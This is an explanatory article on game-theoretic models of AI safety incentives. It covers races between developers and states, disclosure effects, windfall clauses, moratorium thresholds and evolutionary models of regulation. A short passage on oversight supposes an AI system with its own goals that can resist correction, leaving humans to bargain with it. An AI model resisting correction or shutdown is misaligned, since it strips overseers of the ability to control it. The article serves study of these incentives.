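# Formal Models of AI Safety Incentives: Races, Oversight, Corrigibility and Bargaining

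## What a formal model of safety incentives contains

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its modern form in the 1940s with *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, and John Nash soon added the concept of equilibrium that most applications still use. Economists have since applied the theory to auctions and price wars, and strategists have applied it to arms races and nuclear deterrence. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from AI systems, use it to study incentives. They ask when safe behaviour will result if AI developers, the bodies that supervise them and perhaps the AI systems themselves each pursue their own ends.

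Even a well-intentioned developer that knows caution would be better for everyone, including itself, may hurry because a rival is hurrying. Whether it hurries depends on quantities such as the size of the prize and the likelihood of a disaster, and a modest change in these can make a quite different remedy necessary.

### The parts of a game

A game specifies who the players are, what actions each can take, the order in which they move, what each knows when it moves, and what each gets from every possible outcome, expressed as a number called a payoff. Modellers assume that each player maximises its expected payoff, which is the average of its payoffs across outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

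In a simple model, two AI developers, A and B, compete for a prize worth 10. They simultaneously choose Safe or Fast, and both know all the numbers. If they make the same choice, each gets 5. If only one chooses Fast, it gets 10 − L and the other gets L, the loser's share. Choosing Fast also risks a disaster that leaves both with nothing, with probability r if one developer chooses Fast and r₂ if both do. A developer that chooses Fast against a Safe rival therefore expects (1 − r)(10 − L), and the rival expects (1 − r)L. If both choose Fast, each expects 5(1 − r₂).

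A payoff is meant to include everything the player cares about, which may be more than money. Bonanno's open textbook *Game Theory* (2015) illustrates this with a television show in which two contestants each pick Split or Steal, with $100,000 at stake. The prizes alone do not determine what a rational contestant would do. A contestant who cares only about her own winnings has no reason to Split, but one who ranks a fair division above every other outcome may well do so. The textbook calls it a common mistake, even among game theorists, to assume the selfish ranking without evidence. Anyone who models an AI company as caring only about the prize is making that assumption.

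### Three games from one race

Start with L = 0 and r = r₂ = 0.3. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| | B Safe | B Fast |
|---|---|---|
| A Safe | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| A Fast | 7, 0 | 3.5, 3.5 |

If B plays Safe, A gets 5 from Safe and 7 from Fast. If B plays Fast, A gets 0 from Safe and 3.5 from Fast. A gets more from Fast either way, and the same holds for B. Fast/Fast is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because each developer gets 3.5 from Fast/Fast but would get 5 from Safe/Safe.

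Promises do not help here, because a developer that trusts its rival's promise gains 2 by breaking its own, and one that does not trust it has even more reason to be Fast. The remedy is enforcement, such as a fine on going Fast, and the payoffs in the table indicate how large the fine must be. A fine above 2 removes the gain from cheating a safe rival, but a developer that expects its rival to cheat still prefers Fast until the fine passes 3.5. A fine of 3 therefore makes Safe/Safe an equilibrium but leaves Fast/Fast as another.

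Two equilibria of this kind also appear with no fine at all if the technology is dangerous enough. Keep L = 0 and raise both risks to 0.6:

| | B Safe | B Fast |
|---|---|---|
| A Safe | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| A Fast | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now a developer that chooses Fast against a Safe rival gets 4, less than the 5 it would get by choosing Safe too. Safe/Safe is therefore an equilibrium. Fast/Fast is also one, because a developer that stays Safe alone gets nothing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or settle for a hare apart. Safe is the better choice for a developer only if it puts the chance of its rival being Safe above two thirds. The remedy is to assure each developer that the other will be Safe. An August 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, argues that, strictly speaking, a treaty in such a game needs no enforcement once each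 side is sure that the other will comply, and that the hard part is verification. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar diagnosis of a race between states to superintelligence, which it calls a trust dilemma.

For the third game, let the loser keep something (L = 2), and let a double rush be far more dangerous than a single one (r = 0.3, r₂ = 0.8):

| | B Safe | B Fast |
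|---|---|---|
| A Safe | 5, 5 | 1.4, 5.6 |
| A Fast | 5.6, 1.4 | 1, 1 |

Each developer prefers Fast if the other plays Safe, and Safe if the other plays Fast. This is chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses face. It has two equilibria in which one developer rushes and the other yields, and a third in mixed strategies, meaning that each developer chooses at random with fixed probabilities. In the third, each plays Safe with probability 0.4, which gives its rival an expected payoff of 2.84 from either action. Both then rush 36 percent of the time, and the overall chance of disaster is about 43 percent, compared with 30 percent when exactly one rushes. Even a crude rule about who goes first therefore helps, because it keeps both from rushing at once. A fine just above 0.6 is enough to make Safe the better choice whatever the rival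 does. The fine can be this small because the danger of both rushing already provides most of the deterrence.

Let T be the payoff from being the only fast player, R the payoff when both play Safe, P the payoff when both play Fast, and S the payoff from being the only safe player. The prisoner's dilemma has the ordering T > R > P > S, the stag hunt has R > T > P > S, and chicken has T > R > S > P. A single round of the race played by participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has a different ordering, T > P > R > S (2.4, 2, 1 and 0.6), which is called Deadlock. Both players do better when both are fast than when both are safe, so there is a dilemma only when the accumulated risk of losing everything is also counted.

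Modellers partly decide which game describes AI when they specify the risk. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) have two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme. The first to reach artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can replace human thinking at most tasks), gets A and the other gets B. Any acceleration lowers both countries' payoffs by c, and x is the chance that a baseline country still beats an accelerated one. They find a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c and a game with the stag hunt's two equilibria if the inequality is reversed. They dismiss chicken as generally unrealistic, which is true of their set-up because c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Once a rival has accelerated, holding back lowers a country's chance of winning without making it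 any safer. But if the loss rises to c₂ when both accelerate, the game is chicken whenever c < (0.5 − x)(A − B) < c₂ − c. Abraham and colleagues list the fixed loss among the assumptions that could change the game.

A verbal description rarely determines which game applies. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 1,612 entries from a public catalogue of AI risks by the two-player games that could represent them. The model classified 604 as involving real strategic interaction and matched these to an average of 3.01 of the six candidate games. It had instructions to be generous, which raises the average. Still, someone who calls AI development a prisoner's dilemma has usually chosen the payoffs without saying so.

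### Order, promises and bargains

A payoff table leaves out the order of moves. As Osborne's textbook chapter *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* points out, it treats each player as picking a plan once and for all. Suppose instead that A moves first and B sees A's move before choosing. This solves the problem in the stag hunt, because A can play Safe knowing that B will prefer the 5 from Safe to the 4 from Fast. It doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because B would answer Safe with Fast.

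In Chicken, B might threaten to play Fast whatever A does. If A believes the threat, A plays Safe and B gets 5.6. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither player gains by changing only its own strategy. But the threat is empty, because if A played Fast, B would do better to play Safe (1.4 against 1). A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring the strategies to remain an equilibrium from every point of the game onwards. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium here, A plays Fast and B plays Safe.

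B could make its threat credible with a commitment, which is a binding and irreversible choice made before others move. If B signs an irrevocable contract to go Fast before A decides, A does best to be Safe. The danger is that both sign such contracts at once, which guarantees a collision because both must then go Fast.

The outcome depends on what the players know as well as on timing. Suppose both risks are 0.6 and A knows this, but B believes they are 0.3. A then has private information, which is something one player knows and another does not. B thinks it is in the prisoner's dilemma and goes Fast. A expects this and also goes Fast, for a payoff of 2 rather than 0. They end up at Fast/Fast, although Safe/Safe would have been an equilibrium if both had known the true risks.

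*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) assumes that players act independently, without collaboration or communication. If they can sign binding deals, the model also needs a disagreement point and a bargaining range. The disagreement point is what each player receives if bargaining fails, which is 3.5 each in the prisoner's dilemma above. The bargaining range is the set of agreements that both players prefer to the disagreement point. A binding deal to be Safe secures the whole 10, and if the developers can also make side payments, the bargaining range includes every division that gives A between 3.5 and 6.5 and B the rest.

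Players might also have a common payoff, meaning that both receive the same amount from every outcome. If A and B merged and each counted the joint total as its own, each would receive 10 for Safe/Safe and 7 for every other outcome in the first table. Their interests would no longer conflict, but starting from Fast/Fast, they would gain only if both switched to Safe.

### Three uses of a model

Showing that something is possible takes less evidence than any other use of a model. The stag-hunt table, for example, shows that self-interested rivals could agree to slow down, which people often deny. The proof is most of the evidence a possibility claim needs. A sceptic can check the algebra and ask whether the assumptions are coherent and not absurd, but nobody has to measure r. However, a possibility result doesn't show how often the outcome occurs.

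A comparative static describes how an equilibrium changes when one parameter changes. In the running example with L = 0 and equal risks, Safe/Safe becomes an equilibrium once r passes 0.5. The direction of this effect largely holds in models that are set up differently. Abraham and colleagues subtract a fixed cost, whereas the example multiplies by a chance of survival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a smooth function linking a state's lead to its chance of winning, and allow one state to be ahead. In both models, a higher cost of catastrophe makes mutual restraint easier to sustain. But the result depends on which risk rises. With L = 2 and r = 0.3, raising r₂ alone from 0.3 to 0.8 turns a prisoner's dilemma into chicken. Safe/Safe is not an equilibrium in either game, because r₂ does not affect the incentive to be the only fast one.

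The location of the threshold is much less robust than the direction of the effect. It is 50 percent in the example only because disaster leaves each developer with zero. If disaster is valued at −40, the threshold drops to 10 percent. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* likewise puts it at 10 percent for a player who considers doom nine times as bad as winning is good. Applying a comparative static to actual events also requires evidence that the parameter has changed in the minds of decision-makers. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, polls and the founding of government safety institutes as signs that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. These are decent evidence of concern but weaker evidence of what a government would give up.

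Predicting how particular players will act requires the most evidence, namely observed behaviour in conditions close to those of the model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, the game began as a test of how people behave. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row to see whether people would learn to reach the equilibrium. When a game has several equilibria, the theory alone does not determine which to expect, and Roussel and colleagues state that their framework does not predict what a rival will play.

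The results of Cobben and colleagues show how wide the gap can be. They turned the catalogued risks into 1,535 short scenarios and asked 15 language models, since overtaken by newer ones, to advise one of the parties. In a prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium strategy is always to defect. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended cooperating in 98 percent of these scenarios and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2 percent. The cooperative advice may reflect a failure to maximise payoffs, or some models may have given weight to the other party's interests and so faced a different game from the one specified. The results cannot distinguish between these explanations, and advising someone in a one-off story is quite different from acting for oneself in a long competition. Still, the results are evidence against predicting an AI system's behaviour from the payoff table alone.

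### Who plays whom

The players in the games so far have been equals, which fits the relationship between developers reasonably well. Formal work on that relationship goes back to a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which developers choose how much safety to give up for speed.

Symmetric two-by-two games model oversight poorly. Cobben and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark leaves out the asymmetry between an overseer and an AI system, the sequence of moves in an inspection, and private information. An overseer is the person or body that can check, correct or stop a developer or an AI system. It typically knows less than the party it oversees, and each check uses some of its resources, so it must decide when to check and how to respond to what it finds. Mixed strategies, such as inspecting at random times, matter here because a developer that knows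 the inspection timetable can behave well only when it expects an inspection.

When the players are a human and an AI system, the payoffs themselves are uncertain. The two may share a payoff that only the human knows, which can give the system a reason to defer, meaning to wait for a human decision instead of acting on its own. The off-switch game models this choice. If the system instead has its own goals, its designers need another source of corrigibility, the property that lets humans correct a system or shut it down without resistance. If they can't find one and the system is able to resist, the two sides are left to bargain, and the outcome depends on what each could get without a deal.

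## Developers who trade safety for speed

In real races, developers can be more or less careful, and one of them is usually ahead. A choice between Safe and Fast leaves out both features. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes them in a model of a one-shot race. The paper first appeared as a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, then in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. Many later models build on it.

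### Capability, skipped safety and enmity

Each of n teams is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c + (1 − s), its capability plus the safety it skips, finishes first. The winner's AI system works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only that system runs, so the other teams' precautions don't affect whether it causes a disaster.

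A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors call e enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity need not involve hatred, since it is also high between polite competitors if the winner takes nearly everything.

The size of μ determines how much capability matters. Skipping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 0.5, the weakest team can overtake the strongest by being reckless, but if μ is 5, it usually can't.

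### How much safety a lead buys

Suppose every team knows every capability, and the leader is ahead of the nearest follower by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by going just below s − d, because it has to make up the whole gap by skipping precautions. It would then win and expect about s − d. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − e)s. The follower therefore declines to overtake when

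s − d ≤ (1 − e)s, which is the same as s ≤ d/e.

The leader's payoff from winning is s, so the leader picks the highest safety level that doesn't invite a challenge. That level is d/e, or 1 if the lead d is at least as large as e.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity (e) of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With e = 0.5, it chooses 0.4. The follower could then overtake by cutting its own safety to 0.2, for a payoff of 0.2, but it gets the same payoff by staying behind, because it values a safe win by the leader half as much as its own. Doubling the lead instead of halving the enmity would also have raised the leader's safety to 0.4. If the lead is zero, both teams take no precautions, however slight their enmity.

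The follower's recklessness keeps the leader from choosing more safety. In the example with e = 0.5, the follower chooses safety 0.2 and would win if the leader became any more careful. If the follower chose full safety, the leader could do so too and still finish first.

### Why knowing more can be worse

Armstrong and his co-authors compare this case with two others. In one, no team knows even its own capability, so all choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases the team would have won anyway. The expected gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), with s capped at 1.

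In the other case each team knows only its own capability x. It then chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1, so strong teams are careful and weak ones gamble. Averaging over all the capabilities that chance might deal out gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | μ | e | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
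| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A team that doesn't know its own capability hesitates to cut corners, because it may be adding risk to a race it would have won anyway. Once teams know their own capabilities, the weak ones no longer have that reason for caution. But a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which becomes very unlikely as μ grows (the risk falls in proportion to 1/μⁿ). When teams know everyone's capabilities, strong teams can also become reckless, because two of them may discover that they are nearly level. That risk falls only in proportion to 1/μ. Full disclosure is usually the most dangerous, but in the last row, where capability and enmity both count for little, teams that know only their own capability take more risk than teams that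 know everyone's.

Adding teams always raises the risk when teams know either no one's capability or everyone's, unless the risk is zero and stays zero. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers it from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent, because the winner is less likely to have low capability when more teams compete.

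"Information" here means knowledge of capabilities before developers make a single choice, all at the same time. Nobody can see a rival slow down and respond, so the question of observing a rival's conduct doesn't arise, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Racing to Ruin*. The result is therefore not an argument against monitoring an agreement.

These models do not settle whether developers should publish their research, because they disagree about whether haste still gives a lab a private advantage once findings are shared. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), labs that publish all capability findings immediately slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly, because no lab can get ahead. In the Armstrong race, equal capability is the worst case, because a team can still get ahead by skipping precautions. Gan concedes that real releases are late and incomplete,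 which restores some of the advantage of haste.

### When the stronger team can lose

In the original race the highest score always wins, even by a hair. That makes a near-tie extremely dangerous, and the case against disclosure depends on near-ties. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, put luck into the contest. They model two states, and a state whose score is ahead by k wins with probability

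1 / (1 + exp(−mk)).

They call m decisiveness. A developer with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time at m = 1, 73 percent at m = 5 and 98 percent at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the strategies under public information approach those in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors.

The race is still at least as safe when states don't know even their own capabilities as when they do. But whether they should learn each other's capabilities now depends on m. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity 0.9 and μ = 1.44, disclosure adds risk when m is above about 6 and reduces it below that. When rivals are tied, a small gain in score raises the chance of winning by about m/4 times that gain, so evenly matched rivals who know each other's capabilities become much more careful as m falls. When capabilities are secret, the danger comes mainly from laggards who don't know their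 relative position, and their behaviour changes more slowly as m falls. When m is close to zero, everybody is safe because cutting corners gains almost nothing.

So the "curse of too much information", as the original paper calls it, holds only in some races, and even there it may be small. For the same enmity and μ, Armstrong et al.'s formulas give a risk of about 49 percent with or without disclosure.

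Decisiveness probably rises as a technology matures, which suggests that disclosure is safer early than late. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing on fission. By 1942, the uncertainty had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take, and it accepted more risk to finish.

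The other cases are less persuasive. The missile race of the late 1950s is meant to show the danger of secrecy with a wide gap. The Soviet Union boasted of its missiles, the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. But the Air Force was badly wrong about its rival, whereas states in the model have correct beliefs about the spread of capabilities. South Africa's hidden nuclear programme is the example of secrecy with a narrow gap, but a country that had built six weapons by 1990 was still far behind a superpower. The cases show that the mechanisms are conceivable, but they don't test the model, because the paper picks one case for each combination of gap and secrecy.

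A further extension includes the risk from the loser's carelessness, since developers test systems before anyone has won and the eventual loser's tests can also go wrong. If overall safety is the average of the two safety levels and enmity is 0.9, states that know nothing about their capabilities choose only 55 percent of the safety they would otherwise choose (unless the ceiling of 1 binds). This is because each state bears all the loss of speed from its own caution, but part of the benefit goes to its rival.

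### Sharing the prize

Enmity raises the danger in all these cases, and a contract might lower it. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to give away much of any extreme profits they make. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added this promise to the Armstrong race model.

Let the winner donate a share τ of the prize, and let g be the loss a company feels when money goes to the chosen causes instead of to itself, on the same scale as e. A safe win is now worth 1 − τg. A rival's safe win is worth (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − g), because the loser values the donation as well. The companies then behave as if their enmity were

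e(1 − τ) / (1 − τg).

In the earlier example with a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader chose safety 0.2. If g = 0.2, a pledge of half the prize cuts effective enmity to 0.56 and raises safety to 0.36, while a pledge of five sixths gives complete safety. With the larger pledge, the leader gives away most of the prize, but its payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.83 because without the pledge a disaster would probably have destroyed everything.

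Companies can benefit from pledging without caring strongly about the causes. With two companies, μ = 2 and e = 0.5, companies that sign before they know their capabilities benefit from pledging the whole prize as long as g is no more than about 0.4. If they sign afterwards, a leader that would otherwise have chosen safety s accepts a suitable clause whenever g ≤ 1/(1 + s). A leader so far ahead that it is already fully safe would refuse, because it would gain nothing and lose the donation.

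Bova and colleagues conclude that an early promise is credible, since companies that later learn their positions would seldom prefer to have no clause. But credibility also requires that the winner be willing to pay. A company that has already won no longer needs its rivals to be cautious and has every reason to keep the money, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that it might be able to obstruct a court. They suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, which solves the problem of getting companies to join but doesn't stop a winner from refusing to pay.

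The clause also looks strong because teams in the Armstrong race hurry only to beat someone, so at zero enmity they are perfectly safe. Gan's labs also value early arrival for its own sake, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. If development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, Gan estimates that the contest for the prize causes 65 percent of the risk that racing adds relative to a common speed rule. If the chance is 25 percent, the contest's share is 44 percent. These figures are averages over two calculation methods and use illustrative inputs, but they suggest that sharing the prize would leave much of the danger in place.

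### When a halt is in a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues use the same elements to ask whether two rival states would halt work on superintelligence. Each state either races or pauses. If both make the same choice, a state with lead Δ wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), the curve of Emery-Xu and colleagues with σ in place of 1/m. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85. Racing adds 0.15 to its lead over a pausing rival, but creates a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. Pausing carries no risk. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If there is one, both states lose C.

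If two evenly matched states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 both pause, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races alone wins 82 percent of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is below 0.5 when C exceeds 1.6. If the rival is racing, however, a state that pauses wins only 18 percent of the time, and most of the danger remains because the rival will probably win. Pausing is then better only if C exceeds 8.9.

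A self-interested state will therefore halt whatever its rival does when C is above 8.9. When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, it will halt only if it expects its rival to halt too, as in the stag hunt. When C is below 1.6, both states race.

The outcomes are different when one state has a lead. If the lead is 0.2, both states race when C is below about 1.4. Between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. Above about 3.6 the laggard pauses too, so whether the halt holds depends on the state that is behind.

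The formulas in their appendix make it easy to try other numbers. For level states, the values of C above which a halt pays are:

| Assumptions | If the rival halts | Even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, racing risk 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| W = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Racing risk 30%, speed gain also doubled | 0.6 | 21.3 |
| Racing risk 30%, speed gain unchanged | 0.3 | 3.1 |
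| Racing risk 5%, speed gain unchanged | 6.8 | 32.1 |

There is always some value of C at which halting is worthwhile, but the thresholds depend heavily on the model's other parameters, as in the simpler games. Raising the assumed risk can move the thresholds up or down, because a single parameter sets both how dangerous racing is and how much speed it adds. Doubling that parameter makes a trusted halt easier to justify and a halt against a racing rival much harder. If danger rises without any gain in speed, both become easier to justify.

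The 15 percent comes from surveys of AI researchers, and Roussel and colleagues warn of considerable uncertainty about it. In one survey, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance of outcomes as bad as extinction at 10 percent or more. But these answers concern the danger of advanced AI in general, while the model's figure should be the extra danger of racing compared with pausing. If a pausing winner still carried a 5 percent risk and racing gave the same speed advantage, the lower threshold would rise from 1.6 to 2.7. One of the pausing states also still goes on to win, so the "pause" describes two very careful programmes better than a moratorium in which nobody builds superintelligence.

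The value of W is just as open to dispute. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. If they are right, W would be below 1 and a halt would be more attractive.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, raising the catastrophe cost C has the same effect on incentives as lowering the enmity between rivals in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors. Adding C to every payoff and dividing by 1 + C leaves the incentives unchanged and gives the original payoffs, with enmity equal to W/(1 + C). With W = 1, the two thresholds for evenly matched states correspond to enmities of 0.39 and 0.10. Setting C above 1 is therefore less of a departure from the earlier model than Roussel and colleagues suggest. Their all-or-nothing choice is new, and it allows both racing and pausing to be equilibria.

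*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about C. In Tan's model, the race is already under way and each side decides when to deploy. Catastrophe would harm both sides equally whoever deployed first, so the harm cancels out when a state compares leading with following. A larger catastrophe therefore deters nobody and only enlarges what Tan calls the suicide region, where states deploy although they expect to lose by it. The same cancellation would occur in the moratorium model if a state's pause had no effect on the overall danger. Which model applies to a government therefore depends on how much its own restraint would reduce the chance of catastrophe if its rival kept going. For cases where restraint would make very little difference, Tan proposes making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage, or sharing the prize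 through a windfall clause.

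## Repeated races and how people and language models play them

In the Armstrong race, each developer sets its safety level once. Real developers face the choice again with every product, earn money along the way and can see how their rivals behave. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) puts these features into a repeated race. Later researchers added sanctions, rewards and networks to it, and others have had people and language models play it.

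### From one round to the whole race

Two developers need W steps to finish. In each round, both choose Safe or Unsafe. A Safe developer pays a cost c and advances one step, while an Unsafe one pays nothing and advances s steps, where s is greater than 1. They share a market benefit b in proportion to their speeds. With probability q, the market finds out that an Unsafe developer has cut corners, and that developer earns nothing in the round. A developer's payoff from one round is:

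| | Rival Safe | Rival Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | b/2 − c | (1 − q)b/(s + 1) + qb − c |
| Unsafe | (1 − q)sb/(s + 1) | (1 − q²)b/2 |

Suppose b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, with no chance of discovery (q = 0). An Unsafe developer facing a Safe rival supplies 1.5 of the 2.5 units of combined speed, so it gets 60 percent of the benefit, or 2.4. The rival gets 1.6, minus 1 for safety, which leaves 0.6. Two Safe developers get 1 each, and two Unsafe ones get 2 each. If q rises to 0.5, the Unsafe developer's payoff against a Safe rival falls from 2.4 to 1.2, and the rival's rises from 0.6 to 1.8, because half the time the rival gets the whole benefit.

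Whoever finishes first also wins a prize B, and developers that tie split it. A developer that was Unsafe throughout then loses everything with probability r, and one that was Unsafe half the time loses everything with probability r/2. With W = 100, B = 10,000, r = 0.6 and q = 0, the average payoffs per round are:

| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 51 | 0.6 |
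| Always Unsafe | 61 | 30.8 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. At r = 0.7, the payoffs in the bottom row fall to 45.7 and 23.1, and the game becomes a stag hunt with two equilibria.

### Copying instead of calculating

To find out which behaviour will prevail, Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory. It replaces the perfectly rational player with a population whose members copy whoever is doing better. A developer with payoff f compares itself with another whose payoff is g, and adopts the other's strategy with probability

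1 / (1 + exp(−β(g − f))).

At β = 0.1, a developer has a 73 percent chance of copying a rival that earns 10 more than it does, and a 95 percent chance if the rival earns 30 more. Developers occasionally try a strategy at random, so the population never settles permanently on one. The model's output is the share of time the population spends in each strategy.

Players in such a population don't have to know the risks in advance or work out what rivals will do, which makes the method suitable for a technology with little data. The method also gives a way to select between two equilibria, because a large population favours the strategy that earns more against an even mix of both. But it is less realistic in another way, since learning by imitation takes many races and many racers (100 in most of the simulations), whereas a handful of companies may compete for AI supremacy only once.

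### Short races

When the prize is much larger than the earnings from each round, developers as a group do better if everyone is Safe, provided that r > 1 − 1/s. But Safe behaviour spreads only when r > 1 − 1/(3s). The 3 appears because an Unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a Safe rival and half of it against an Unsafe one, while a Safe developer wins half against a Safe rival and nothing against an Unsafe one.

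For s = 1.5, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, developers become Safe without outside pressure. Between 33 and 78 percent, they become Unsafe and are worse off, so Han and colleagues see a need for regulation. Below 33 percent, they become Unsafe and earn more than they would by being Safe. Han and colleagues warn that safety rules would reduce welfare in this range.

A third strategy, which starts Safe and then copies the rival's last move, sustains cooperation in many repeated games but not in this one, because a developer that is Safe for even one round against an Unsafe rival never makes up the lost half step and so loses the prize. Adding more developers enlarges the zone in which regulation is needed, since one Unsafe developer is enough to beat all the Safe ones.

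The claim that unsafe development is harmless at low risk depends on defining welfare as the developers' average payoff, which excludes outsiders. At r = 0.3, developers average 53.9 if all are Unsafe and 51 if all are Safe. This advantage would disappear if each disaster also reduced outsiders' payoffs by about a fifth of a Safe developer's payoff. Han and colleagues report that the results hold when a setback also harms the other developers, but this extension still excludes harm to outsiders.

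The other assumption is that payoffs are measured per round. Two Unsafe developers share the same prize as two Safe ones, but they get it in 67 rounds instead of 100, so the formula treats their prize as about 50 percent larger. That makes sense if the winners can immediately start another race of equal value. If the prize comes only once and its date hardly matters, the total payoff is the better measure. The 33 percent threshold then falls to less than 1 percent, so almost the entire zone in which regulation does harm depends on how much an earlier finish is worth.

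### Long races

If W is a million, the prize adds almost nothing to each round, so payoffs depend mainly on the market benefit. A developer that copies its rival now does well. Against an Unsafe rival, it loses a little in the first round and matches it from then on. Because it finishes second, it also avoids the disaster risk, which the payoff formula applies to the winner. With no chance of discovery, this strategy spreads against Unsafe once r passes 25 percent, but developers as a group earn more by being Unsafe until r reaches 50 percent. Between 25 and 50 percent, they are more careful than is good for their own profits, and Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking.

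That recommendation is even more fragile than the one for short races. The 50 percent threshold comes from assuming that safety costs 1 out of revenue of 2. If safety cost a tenth of revenue, the threshold would be 10 percent. The recommendation again leaves out outsiders.

Discovery matters much more in long races than in short ones. In a long race with q = 0.5, Safe beats Unsafe at every level of r, because an Unsafe developer loses half its income and its rival takes the market. In a short race, lost rounds matter little to a developer that still wins the prize.

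### Sanctions, rewards and networks

If speed wins short races, safe developers might try to slow down the unsafe ones. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds a developer that is always Safe and punishes an Unsafe rival by slowing it down, which also slows the punisher somewhat. The game has no regulator, but the developer could punish a rival by reporting misconduct or refusing to share research.

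If the sanction reduces both developers' speeds by 1, the punisher stops and the Unsafe developer continues at a speed of 0.5. The Unsafe developer still wins, but it takes so long that its payoff per round drops sharply, and the level of risk above which punishers displace it falls from 78 to 60 percent. If the sanction stops both completely, this threshold falls to 33 percent and the dilemma disappears. A sanction can therefore work even if it hurts the punisher as much as its target, which is unusual in models of punishment. However, a sanction that slows the target a lot and the punisher only a little also suppresses unsafe development where the model counts it as beneficial.

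Rewards work more indirectly. A rewarding developer slows itself down to speed up a Safe partner, and gains ground against Unsafe rivals only if the partner speeds up by more than the rewarder slows down. Ordinary Safe developers then accept the help without returning it and displace the rewarders. Rewarders therefore stay rare, but they help bring the population back from Unsafe to Safe. Punishment usually reduces unsafe behaviour more than rewards do, except when rewards are large and speed up the partner by much more than they slow down the rewarder.

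Han and colleagues prefer rewards when the risk is unknown, because rewards don't suppress low-risk innovation in their model, and sanctions when the risk is clearly high. Their case for rewards relies on there being conditions under which recklessness benefits everyone in the race. It is weakened because those conditions nearly disappear when payoffs are totalled rather than averaged, or when effects on outsiders are counted.

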